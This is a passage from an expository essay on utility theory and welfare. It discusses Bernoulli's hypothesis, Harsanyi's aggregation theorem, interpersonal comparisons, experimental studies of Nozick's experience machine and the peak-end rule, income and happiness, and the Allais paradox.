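Counting only informed desires may not solve the problem of manipulated desires. A man whose partner has bullied him for years may want above all to please her, even after he learns every fact about how she treats him. We could exclude desires produced by bullying, but our reason would probably be that the relationship is bad for him, and then his preferences would no longer determine what is good for him.

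Mara and the bullied man can both have utility functions, because their preferences can satisfy all the axioms. The cases show only that something isn't necessarily better for a person just because she prefers it.

### One unit of good for certain

Now suppose that a woman always does prefer what is better for her. The second assumption could still be false. If w is the amount of good in an outcome and u is her utility, the assumption is that

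u = a·w + b,

where a is a positive number and b is any number. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis, because Daniel Bernoulli seems to have relied on it in his solution to the St Petersburg game.

Bernoulli's hypothesis implies that a gamble is exactly as good for a person as getting its average amount of good for certain. *What is risk aversion* applies the idea of risk aversion to any measurable good, not just money. Under the hypothesis, a person who prefers what is better for her is never risk averse about her own good.

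Suppose the woman can have one unit of good for certain or an even chance of two units or none. The average is one unit either way. If her utility is the square root of her good, the certain unit has a utility of 1, and the gamble has an expected utility of

½ × √2 + ½ × √0 ≈ 0.71.

She prefers the certain unit. She would even exchange the gamble for half a unit, since √0.5 is also about 0.71. She is maximising expected utility, and her preferences satisfy the axioms. A second woman, whose utility equalled her good and who was indifferent between the certain unit and the gamble, would satisfy them too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to both women, so it can't show that utility equals good.

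To cast doubt on the hypothesis that utility measures a person's good, Broome imagines that the goodness of a person's day depends on how many hours she spends thinking about deep problems in philosophy. One hour for certain could quite plausibly be better for her than an even chance of two hours or none. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the second hour probably adds less good than the first, in which case hours don't measure her good. The example can't rule that out without a way to measure good that doesn't depend on gambles.

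Bernoulli's Latin word was *emolumentum*, which the English translation renders as "utility", though Broome thinks "good" or "benefit" would be better. Bernoulli had seen that a person need not be risk-neutral about money, and Broome calls it an easy next step to see that a person need not be risk-neutral about good either. It seems nobody took that step for two centuries, and Broome thinks this is why expected utility theory fell into disrepute among economists before von Neumann and Morgenstern revived it.

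### Arrow and Harsanyi

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that we could replace a person's utilities with their squares if we also described her as maximising the average of the square roots of the new numbers. We redescribed Mara's choices in the same way when we supposed that she averaged the square roots of her desires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers make the rule simpler, which is useful for describing behaviour, but Arrow saw no reason to give them any special ethical significance. If we did, he wrote, the distribution of income would be "governed by the tastes of individuals for gambling".

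A calculation illustrates his worry. Suppose we must divide 100 pounds between two people who benefit equally from every pound. One is neutral about risk, so his utility is proportional to his share. The other is cautious, and her utility is proportional to the square root of her share. We set each person's utility at 0 for nothing and 1 for the whole 100. The sum of their utilities is then highest when the cautious person gets 25 pounds and the other gets 75. She gets a third as much as he does because she dislikes gambling, even though the division involves no risk.

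John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, disagreed, writing in 1975 that these utilities are mainly meant to indicate the "subjective importance" a person assigns to her goals, not her attitude to risk. Broome replies that Harsanyi relied on the ordinary associations of the word "utility". Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined the numbers so that their averages would match a person's choices between gambles, and that definition does not make them a measure of importance for ethics.

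### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi had a better argument available, from a theorem he had proved in 1955. He stated it in terms of preferences, but Broome restates it in terms of what is better for people, so that it no longer needs the first assumption. It has three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for her satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
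2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall also satisfies the axioms.
3. If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else, it is better overall.

By the theorem, the overall value of an outcome is then the sum of people's utilities, measured in suitable units.

Two people and a coin are enough to show why. Let V(a, b) be the overall value of an outcome that gives Mara a utility of a and her friend Omar a utility of b, and let V(0, 0) be 0. In one lottery, heads gives them a and b, and tails gives them both 0. In another, heads gives Mara a and Omar 0, while tails gives Mara 0 and Omar b. Mara has an even chance of a or 0 in both lotteries, and Omar has an even chance of b or 0. The lotteries are equally good for each of them, so by the third premise they are equally good overall.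 By the second premise, the value of each lottery is the average of its possible results:

½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b).

Since V(0, 0) is 0, we have V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). The overall value is therefore a part that depends only on Mara's utility plus a part that depends only on Omar's. By a similar argument, each part rises in proportion to that person's utility.

The theorem's implications for ethics depend on whether Bernoulli's hypothesis is true. If utility equals good, the theorem supports utilitarianism, because the best outcome is the one with the most total good. Giving Mara and Omar one unit of good each is then just as good as giving one of them two and the other none. If utility is instead the square root of good, the equal division has a value of 2 and the unequal one about 1.41. The theorem then supports prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more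 the worse off the recipient is.

The same square root that makes inequality bad also makes the woman's gamble worse for her than the certain unit. Broome finds this surprising, because inequality between people raises questions of fairness, while a risk one person takes with her own good does not.

He then uses the theorem to defend Bernoulli's hypothesis. To define quantities of good, he suggests that one benefit is larger than another if it counts for more when we weigh them against each other. Suppose outcome x is better for a person than y, y is better than z, and having y for certain is better for her than an even chance of x or z. The possible loss from y to z then outweighs the possible gain from y to x, so we might conclude that the loss is the larger difference in good. The loss is also larger in utility, because u(y) must be more than the average of u(x) and u(z).

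Broome admits that the argument is weak on its own, since the gamble may be worse only because risk is bad. The theorem strengthens it by showing that the same utilities also determine how her gains and losses weigh against other people's, even when nothing is uncertain. If one set of numbers works both for risk and for comparisons between people, there is more reason to think it measures her good. *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (Broome 1992) extends the approach to good at different times.

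This defence is much better than Harsanyi's appeal to the word "utility", but it isn't conclusive. Prioritarians can accept the theorem and deny that utility measures good, though they then need another account of what a quantity of good is. Others reject a premise. In the coin example, if a and b are equally good for the two people, the first lottery always leaves them equally well off, while the second always leaves one worse off than the other. Someone who values equality for its own sake may think the first is better, which contradicts the third premise.

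The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. If Mara and Omar both need the only dose of a medicine, and it would be equally good for either of them to have it, tossing a coin for it still seems better than simply giving it to Mara, but the axioms don't allow the coin toss to be better.

### Whether good had a scale already

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a version of Arrow's objection against Harsanyi's theorem. They argued that even if the best outcome has the highest sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, Harsanyi hadn't shown that those utilities measure wellbeing, so he hadn't proved utilitarianism. Harsanyi called Sen's proposal to keep utility and wellbeing separate a "camouflage operation", because it would mean using people's utilities to judge policies while refusing to call them welfare.

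Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, suggests that the two sides differed over what gives a word its meaning. Harsanyi may have thought that a quantity needs a method of measurement, which gambles provided. Sen thought he could tell by introspection how large a gain in welfare was. Greaves rejects both positions and tentatively argues that "wellbeing" had no settled scale before decision theory. Some lives clearly went better than others, but it was unclear whether one improvement was exactly twice another. Harsanyi would then have been making a vague idea precise rather than confusing two precise ideas.

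Her proposal changes how we should read the square root example, where we assumed that units of good already existed and asked whether utility rose in proportion to them. If they didn't exist, Bernoulli's hypothesis is a decision about how to measure good, and we can judge it by how well it fits the other comparisons we want to make. But Sen's side still has a point, because many of us would say, without thinking about gambles, that losing a leg is more than twice as bad as breaking one. If such judgements are firm enough, a scale that contradicted them would be a poor measure of wellbeing.

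### Value and caution in one curve

A person's utility for money may curve because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last, or because she dislikes risk. Economists generally accept that we can't distinguish these explanations within expected utility theory. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue that we can if we have a second good to compare with money.

They call this good a yardstick. Suppose it is hours of free time. We first ask, with no gambles involved, how many hours a person would find exactly as good as each sum of money. Her answers give a function f, the value of money to her in hours. We then look at her gambles. If the amount of free time she already has never affects her choices between gambles for money, her utility for money must have the form

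u(m) = g(f(m)), where g(x) = x or g(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α.

The number α measures her attitude to risk itself, and she is averse to it when α is positive. The standard measure of risk aversion at a given amount of money, −u″/u′, then splits into two parts:

−f″(m)/f′(m) + α·f′(m).

The first part comes from the falling value of money and the second from caution.

Every dollar is worth the same to a company that only wants profit, so f is a straight line, but the company can still be averse to risk. Real companies buy insurance, although economists often conclude that a company like this must be neutral about risk. Suppose that α is 1 when we count in millions of dollars, and the company has a 1% chance of losing a million. Its average loss is $10,000, but it would pay up to about $17,000 for insurance that covers the full million.

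Alaoui and Penta are right that a curved utility function doesn't by itself show that money has diminishing value. But their method doesn't measure a person's good, because f gives the value of money in hours of free time, and a tenth hour may do her less good than the first. We would have to assume that every hour does her equal good. Their form for g also excludes the square root. A person whose utility is the square root of her total becomes more willing to take risks as she gets more free time, so her free time would affect which gambles she accepts. Rabin's theorem also still applies to their method, because it depends on the shape of the whole curve, whatever produces that shape.

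### Choosing by value instead of preference

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood thinks that decision theorists should stop basing rational choice on preferences. In ordinary English, to prefer something is to like it more or to choose it, and some theorists also use the word to mean judging it better. He argues that none of these meanings is adequate for the theory.

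A person can have conflicting likings without being irrational. He can enjoy a friend's wit and dislike his heartlessness, and so both like and dislike his company. Choices can also depend on what else is available. Suppose a man finds careers in the army and the church too different to rank, so he would consider either. If an army career that pays $500 more becomes available, he rules out the original army career but not the church. He now appears to prefer the church to the original army career, though he had no preference before. No utility function can fit his choices if each career must keep the same number in both situations.

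Judgements of value also need to be weighed by how much better one option might be. Suppose a woman is 55% sure that option A is better than option B, but only by 1 unit, and 45% sure that B is better by 100. She thinks A is probably better, but she should choose B, because it is better by about 44 units on average. Wedgwood concludes that expected goodness guides her choice, and that preference and utility add nothing.

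His argument depends on refusing to treat preferences as dispositions. He says mere dispositions aren't subject to the demands of rationality that apply to actual states of mind. But the stamp collector's dispositions cost her money, so a defender of Guala's account has good reason to hold them to some standard.

Bernoulli's hypothesis is also a problem for Wedgwood. He accepts that a rational person could prefer 100 units of some good for certain to an even chance of 0 or 201, although the gamble's average is 100.5. So he proposes that rational choice maximises a special kind of goodness, "choiceworthiness", for which the average is always the right guide. This can't be the same as a person's own good, because the most choiceworthy act may be a sacrifice. And if we can measure an option's choiceworthiness only by asking what it would be rational to risk, it explains rational choice no better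 than utility did.

### Adding up different people

Even if Bernoulli's hypothesis were true, we couldn't yet add one person's utilities to another's. Suppose a town can build a concert hall or a swimming pool. Mara prefers the hall, and Omar prefers the pool.

| | Concert hall | Swimming pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | 3 | 1 |
| Omar | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |
| Omar, with all his utilities multiplied by 10 | 20 | 30 |
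| New total | 23 | 31 |

The hall wins on the first set of numbers and the pool on the second, though both sets describe Omar's preferences equally well because his unit is arbitrary. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the unit. As Greaves explains, separate rankings for each person contain no comparison between people, so even with Bernoulli's hypothesis the theorem supports only a weighted sum of wellbeing. Someone must still decide that Mara's and Omar's wellbeing should have equal weight and find a scale that measures both.

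Harsanyi hoped to compare people's utilities using "extended" preferences, such as a preference for living Antony's life, with all his characteristics, over living Cleopatra's. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* instead uses Edgeworth's smallest noticeable increase in happiness. It adds the condition that if at least half the population noticeably prefers one option, their preference should outweigh any opposing preferences too slight for the other half to notice. From this it derives an unweighted sum of utilities. The condition gives more weight to people who notice finer differences, and it isn't obvious that those differences matter as much to them as coarser ones matter to everyone else.

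Many economists concluded that preferences alone give no basis for comparing people. According to Broome, they gave up utilitarianism and kept only the Pareto principle, under which one state of affairs is better than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The town can't use this principle to choose between the hall and the pool, because Mara and Omar disagree.

Some economists assumed that one person's good can be compared with another's. Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou argued that moving money from rich to poor raises total wellbeing, because each extra pound does a person less good than the last. That reason applies only to one person at different levels of wealth, so to compare two people they also had to assume that money does everyone the same amount of good. Edgeworth thought some people were more "susceptible" to money's benefits than others, and he accepted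 that they should then have more of it.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more utility from anything we give it than we lose by giving it up. A utilitarian who wants the largest total utility would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to the monster.

This is a serious objection to utilitarian ethics, but not to utility functions. The objection depends on three assumptions: that utility measures good, that the monster's good and ours share a scale, and that we ought to maximise the total. We don't need any of them to represent preferences with a utility function. We could divide all the monster's utilities by a million, and they would still represent its preferences. Other people would have utility functions too, and someone who strongly prefers not to be eaten would maximise her own expected utility by escaping.

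## Whether people choose what pleases them most

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* also contains a better-known thought experiment about pleasure. Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she wanted. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and feel as if she were writing a great novel or making a friend. She wouldn't know she was in a tank, so that knowledge couldn't spoil her enjoyment. Nozick asked whether we should plug in for life. He expected most of us to refuse, and took this as a sign that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

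Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against the view that only pleasure is good for a person. But refusing to enter the machine would also count against psychological hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain motivate people, because someone who refuses seems to turn down the more pleasant life.

Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, makes a similar argument without the machine. He says that people want actual success, love and respect rather than the illusion of them, even if they could never tell the difference. Parents who make sacrifices for their children may feel happy about it, but he thinks their own happiness is a secondary consideration. He also repeats a story about Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Freud's choice is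 better evidence than people's guesses about the machine, because he had to live with the pain.

### Testing the experience machine

Nozick didn't check how many people would refuse. Weijers put the scenario to 79 first-year students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and 66 chose reality. But some of their reasons had little to do with reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had ignored the terms of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people.

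In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a test that reversed the starting point. He told American undergraduates to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along by mistake, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. Each group of about 24 students received a different description of their real lives.

| Life outside the machine | Stayed in the machine |
|---|---|
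| No description | 46% |
| "Not at all like" their life so far | 59% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |

If people cared about reality as much as Nozick thought, more of them should have left, especially for Monaco. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Psychologists have found this bias in many ordinary choices. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers describes a survey of electricity customers, some with a reliable, expensive service and others with a cheaper, less reliable one. Both groups were offered the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the one they already had, and only 6% preferred the other group's. *Revisiting status quo bias* (2021), a replication of some classic demonstrations,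 found strong support for the bias in three of four scenarios.

De Brigard's results are easy to overstate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figure of only 13% of subjects choosing reality comes from the version in which reality was a prison. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) also points out that reversing the starting point makes the bias favour the machine rather than removing it.

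Weijers tried to remove it by asking students about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had most of his enjoyable experiences in the machine. Boris must now choose one for good, and won't remember choosing. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, 55% of the students said the machine.

Attachment to the present explains only part of the difference between this result and the 16% who would enter Nozick's machine. In a set of conference slides titled *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) breaks the difference into steps. Rewriting Nozick's scenario to remove distractions raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and splitting the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality added another 12.

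Boris would also have a much more enjoyable life in the machine. Someone could value reality and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. 73 of them said he should choose reality.

The Internet Encyclopedia calls this study severely flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. But I would expect people who saw no difference to split about evenly between the two answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

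Even so, a very slight preference for reality would be enough to produce Rowland's result. It shows that most people value reality, but not how much they value it.

Other people seem to matter at least as much as reality does. In a later survey that Weijers reports, 42% of 140 people said they should accept a place in a machine. He told another 101 people that their families and friends had all plugged into separate machines, and 68% accepted. Weijers concludes that reality isn't worth much to people without their families. But a hedonist could also have predicted the increase, because life outside would be lonelier.

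A drug that changes only how people feel is also more popular than the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 29% would plug in, while 53% would take a pill that provided the pleasant experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the pill as a separate thought experiment because someone who takes it still perceives the real world. This may be why more people accept it.

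De Brigard still thinks that refusals are weak evidence about the value of reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) also points to online worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But those users can log off, and real people control many of the characters they meet.

If status quo bias explains most refusals, that would help someone who thinks only pleasure is good for us, because a biased judgement is poor evidence about value. But it wouldn't help a psychological hedonist, because people who turn down a more pleasant life out of attachment to the one they have are still turning down pleasure.

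### Choosing more pain

Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues gave people a real choice between two painful experiences, unlike the imaginary choice of the experience machine. In their 1993 experiment, 32 men held one hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it in for 30 more while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15 degrees, which was still unpleasant. Half the men did the short trial first.

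The experimenters then let each man choose which trial to repeat. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 men chose it. About four in five of those whose discomfort had eased towards the end chose the long trial.

Kahneman and colleagues explained this with the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode roughly by the average of its worst moment and its last moment, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose a man rates his discomfort every ten seconds, from 0 (none) to 10 (unbearable).

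| Trial | Ratings | Sum | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | (8 + 8)/2 = 8 |
| Long | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5 | 66 | (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 |

The long trial is worse than the short one by total pain but better by the peak-end rule. It is also better by average pain, about 7.3 against 8 for the short trial, so choosing it doesn't by itself show that the peak and the end have special importance. The choice does show that people may fail to add up their pain.

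Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same neglect of duration in a 1996 study of 154 colonoscopies, which lasted from 4 minutes to more than an hour. Patients' later ratings of how bad the examination had been had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the peak pain and the pain at the end, but only 0.03 with the examination's length.

Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman then tested whether doctors could improve patients' memory of a colonoscopy by adding a milder ending. They randomly assigned 682 patients to the ordinary procedure or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end. This was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Patients who had the longer version rated the whole examination 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, versus 4.9 for the others. They were also somewhat more likely to come back for another colonoscopy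 in the following years (odds ratio 1.41).

The effect on ratings was small, but it makes the right choice harder to identify. The extra minutes add pain, but a later examination might find a cancer early and prevent far more pain. A hedonist who counts the patient's whole life could therefore recommend the longer version.

These studies show that choices don't reliably minimise pain, but not that people want anything besides comfort. A man who cared only about avoiding pain, but remembered the long trial as the milder one, would choose to repeat it. To find out whether people knowingly give up pleasure, researchers need to ask them what they expect to feel.

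### Predicted happiness and choice

In a study published in 2012, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones described pairs of options to about 2,700 people, including students at Cornell University, adults in Denver and respondents to a national telephone survey. For each pair, they asked which option would make the person happier, or give her a more satisfying life, and which she thought she would choose.

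One scenario offered two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year, with reasonable hours and time for about seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The second paid $140,000, but its unusual hours left time for only about six hours of sleep. Most people who chose the job they expected to make them less happy chose the higher-paying one.

Across all the scenarios, the predicted ranking matched the choice 83% of the time. The rate varied from under half to over 95%, depending on the scenario, the people and the wording of the question. Random answers would match half the time, so expected happiness is a good guide to choice, and it predicted choices better than any other single factor Benjamin and colleagues measured. But the mismatches followed a pattern. Even when people expected two options to make them equally happy, they tended to choose the one they thought would give them more sense of purpose,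 control over their lives, social status, or happiness for their families.

Benjamin and colleagues selected scenarios in which happiness might conflict with something else, and the choices were hypothetical, so the 83% doesn't estimate how often people choose happiness in daily life. Mara's choice would count as a mismatch if she expected to be happier in job B, and family happiness would help explain it.

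Their second study, published in 2014, used a decision with serious consequences. Medical students in the United States rank the hospital programmes where they would like to train, and a computer matches them using those rankings and the programmes' own rankings of applicants. The procedure gives students little reason to misstate their preferences. Soon after the students submitted their rankings, the researchers asked 561 of them about their top choices, including how happy they expected to be at each and how they rated features such as prestige and social life.

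The students made different trade-offs when they ranked programmes than when they predicted their happiness. Prestige, for example, counted for more in their rankings. Their predictions of life satisfaction came closer to the rankings than their predictions of happiness did, even when the happiness question also covered the years after training. This makes sense if satisfaction includes achieving aims that aren't pleasant in themselves. Still, neither study can rule out that a student who gives up happiness for prestige is mistaken about what matters to her.

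Some psychologists think that pleasure guides choices much more closely. In *Decision making* (Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac, 2007), participants read descriptions of social and political problems with several possible decisions, and rated how pleasant or unpleasant each sentence was to read. Later they tended to choose the decisions they had rated as pleasant, even when told to pick the most rational one. But people probably find it pleasant to read about a policy they approve of, so the ratings would match the choices even if pleasure had nothing to do with why they approved.

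### Income and happiness

If people give up some happiness for money, it matters how much happiness money brings. Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth, who used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, found in 2021 that happiness kept rising with income above that level.

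Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral colleague. They concluded in 2023 that happiness rises steadily with the logarithm of income for most people. Among the unhappiest 15 to 20%, it rises until an income of about $100,000 and then levels off. In a 2024 report, Killingsworth compared the people in the phone data with millionaires and found that the very rich were more satisfied with their lives than people earning over $500,000.

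The logarithm is Bernoulli's curve, although here it describes reported happiness rather than what people would risk. Richer groups are happier on average, but income is a poor measure of how happy any one person is. In the phone data, the correlation between a person's average happiness and the logarithm of her income was only about 0.09. The correlation also doesn't show that money makes people happier, since happier people may find it easier to earn more.

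### A utility function for refusing the machine

People who refuse the machine have sometimes seemed to refute the idea that we maximise utility. They would do so only if "utility" meant pleasure. Suppose a woman gives each life a score p for pleasure, from 0 to 100, and adds 30 points if the life is real:

u = p + 30r, where r is 1 for a real life and 0 for a life in the machine.

A perfect life in the machine has a utility of 100. If her real life scores 80 for pleasure, its utility is 110, so she refuses to enter the machine. If her real life is in a prison and scores 20, its utility is 50, so she enters. Another woman, whose utility equals her pleasure (u = p), would enter in both cases. Both women rank every life consistently, and each can choose between gambles by the expected value of her own utility function.

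The first woman's function also shows why different versions of the experiment can get different answers. She cares about reality in all of them, but whether she plugs in depends on how much pleasure she would give up by refusing. A function could also include terms for her attachment to her friends or to the life she already has. The experiments cast doubt on the claim that r and all the other terms are zero for everybody.

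### The hedonist's replies

Matthew Silverstein, who defended hedonism in 2000, accepts that people want things other than pleasure but argues that pleasure shaped those wants. People who keep in touch with reality usually do better than people who don't, so they learn to value being in touch with it. Harsanyi similarly grants that basing one's life on false assumptions is dangerous. On this view, our reluctance to enter the experience machine comes from a habit that is usually useful but in this case leaves us with less pleasure.

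This may explain where the desire for reality came from, and it gives a hedonist about wellbeing some reason to distrust the intuition. It doesn't support psychological hedonism unless the person is still seeking pleasure when she refuses. Someone may have learned honesty because her parents rewarded it, but it doesn't follow that she now tells the truth only for a reward.

Another reply is that people might refuse to plug in because they find it frightening, just as they put off the dentist although they know they will suffer more later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a plausible explanation for some refusals, but notes that only evidence could show how many. Fear can't easily explain Rowland's results, because his subjects were choosing for a stranger who would forget the choice.

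Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that moral judgements interfere when we compare two equally pleasant lives. A real scientist helps other people, unlike a deceived one, so we may call the real scientist's life better even if it isn't better for the scientist. This is a good reason to be careful about using such comparisons to measure wellbeing. But if people choose reality for moral reasons, they are still motivated by more than their own pleasure.

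### Butler's criticism

Silverstein says that our desires come from pleasure, but Harsanyi points out that we often enjoy something because we already wanted it. A team's victory, for example, would give its fans no pleasure if they hadn't wanted the team to win.

In the 1720s, Bishop Joseph Butler used this point to object to hedonism. He argued that happiness consists largely in getting things we want for their own sake, so a person who wanted only to be happy would have nothing to pursue, except perhaps the avoidance of pain. Kusser and Spohn (1992), in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, turn this into an objection to decision theory. They claim that the usual calculation of expected utility fails when someone values her own states of mind for their own sake.

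The calculation works backwards from consequences. Suppose a student is deciding whether to become a doctor. Let A be the career and B the satisfaction she may get from it. If she values the career in itself by an amount V(A), its total utility is

U(A) = V(A) + U(B) × P(B | A) + U(not B) × P(not B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability that she will be satisfied if she becomes a doctor. For simplicity, let V(A) be 0, satisfaction be worth 100, and a lack of it be worth 0. If her chance of satisfaction is 60%, medicine has a utility of 60. She should choose it over running the family shop, if that has a utility of 50.

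This assumes that she can know the chance of satisfaction before she knows how much she wants to be a doctor. The assumption is harmless for most consequences. For example, her desires affect how many patients she cures only through what she does, so once we know what she does, we can estimate that number without knowing how much she wanted to do it. But her desires can affect her satisfaction directly. Kusser and Spohn describe two men watching the 1988 Super Bowl. When Denver scores the first touchdown, one is delighted and the other gets nervous, because they want different teams to win. A woman may be miserable about one pregnancy and happy about another because she wants a baby only the second time.

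Now suppose the student has an 80% chance of satisfaction as a doctor if she wants medicine more than the shop, and a 20% chance otherwise. If medicine has a utility of 80, she wants it more than the shop, so her chance of satisfaction is 80% and the calculation gives 80 again. If medicine has a utility of 20, she wants it less than the shop, so her chance is 20% and the calculation gives 20. Both utilities are consistent with the calculation, but on the first she should become a doctor, and on the second she should run the shop.

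In general, Kusser and Spohn replace the usual calculation with a condition that the utility x of the career must meet:

x = V(A) + U(B) × P(B | A and U(A) = x) + U(not B) × P(not B | A and U(A) = x).

The unknown x appears on both sides of the equation, so there may be several solutions, as there are for the student, or none. Suppose wanting medicine more than the shop made her so anxious that her chance of satisfaction fell to 20%, while caring less raised it to 80%. A utility of 80 would then lead to a utility of 20, and a utility of 20 to a utility of 80, so there would be no solution. There may be one if the effect is gradual. For example, if her chance of satisfaction falls steadily from 80% at a utility of 0 to 20% at a utility of 100, a utility of 50 gives her a 50% chance, so 50 is a solution.

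Kusser and Spohn doubt that people can pick the highest solution, which for the student would mean wanting medicine as much as possible. She would have to know how satisfying the career would be at each level of desire, which is hard to guess for a life she has never tried. She also can't decide to want something because wanting it would bring her more satisfaction.

The problem also arises for people who aren't hedonists. If the student values curing patients for its own sake, so that V(A) is 10, the two solutions become 30 and 90, and she still has no way to choose between them. Redefining utility as expected satisfaction doesn't help, because her expectation then affects whether she will be satisfied, so she has to know what she expects before she can work out what to expect.

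Kusser and Spohn have found a gap in the theory as a guide to deliberation. A person often can't work out what to want by asking what would satisfy her. The gap is wider the more her present desires affect her later satisfaction. Some of the student's satisfaction will depend on desires she forms during her training. If those would develop the same way whatever she wants now, she can treat them like any other uncertain fact about the future, and her reasoning isn't circular. The same is true of an unfamiliar dish, if wanting it doesn't change how it tastes.

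The argument doesn't show that the student lacks a utility function. The function only has to match her preferences, however she arrived at them. We can still find out what chance of a place at medical school would persuade her to give up the shop. It would be harder to offer her a lottery whose prize was satisfaction as a doctor, because the odds would depend on how much she wanted to be one.

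## Whether real preferences fit any utility function

The student can have a utility function only if her preferences are consistent with one another, and many people's preferences don't seem to be. If a person's preferences violate the axioms, no assignment of numbers can represent them, whether we take utility to be money, pleasure, strength of desire or her own good.

### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version with an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green balls and 1 blue ball. Someone draws a ball, and its colour determines the prize in pounds. You choose between 1A and 1B, and then, separately, between 2A and 2B.

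| Gamble | Red (80%) | Green (19%) | Blue (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1B | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 2A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2B | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0 |

Many people choose 1B and 2A. In the first problem they will probably win nothing anyway, so they try for the larger prize. In the second they can have 1,000 pounds for certain, and they don't want to risk it for another 200.

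Suppose a woman prefers 2A to 2B and maximises expected utility. Then:

1. u(1,000) > 0.80·u(1,000) + 0.19·u(1,200) + 0.01·u(0).
2. Subtracting 0.80·u(1,000) from both sides gives 0.20·u(1,000) > 0.19·u(1,200) + 0.01·u(0).
3. Adding 0.80·u(0) to both sides gives 0.80·u(0) + 0.20·u(1,000) > 0.19·u(1,200) + 0.81·u(0).

The left side of line 3 is the expected utility of 1A, and the right side is the expected utility of 1B. So she must also prefer 1A to 1B. If she prefers 1B, no utility function over these sums of money fits her choices.

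The derivation doesn't depend on what u measures, or even on more money being better. The diminishing value of money can't explain the choices, because the contradiction remains however close u(1,200) is to u(1,000).

The choices violate the independence axiom. Within each problem, a red ball pays the same whichever gamble she picks, so by that axiom the red column shouldn't affect her choice. The green and blue columns are the same in both problems.

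### How often people choose this way

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a similar pair of problems with hypothetical prizes, and 61% made the paradoxical pair of choices. A team led by Kai Ruggeri repeated the 1979 experiments with 4,098 people in 19 countries and reported in 2020 that 94% of the results held up, though often with smaller effects.

How often the paradox appears depends heavily on the experiment's design. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed 81 experiments in 2022 and found that the paradox was most likely to appear when the prizes were large and hypothetical and the middle prize was close to the top one. In some designs, people tended to make the opposite pair of choices, which violates the axiom just as much.

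Allais also described a simpler pattern, the common ratio effect. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives the standard example, in which people often prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is equivalent to a one-in-four chance of facing the first. If we set u(0) at 0, the first preference means u(3,000) is more than 0.8·u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four makes 0.25·u(3,000) more than 0.2·u(4,000), which contradicts the second preference.

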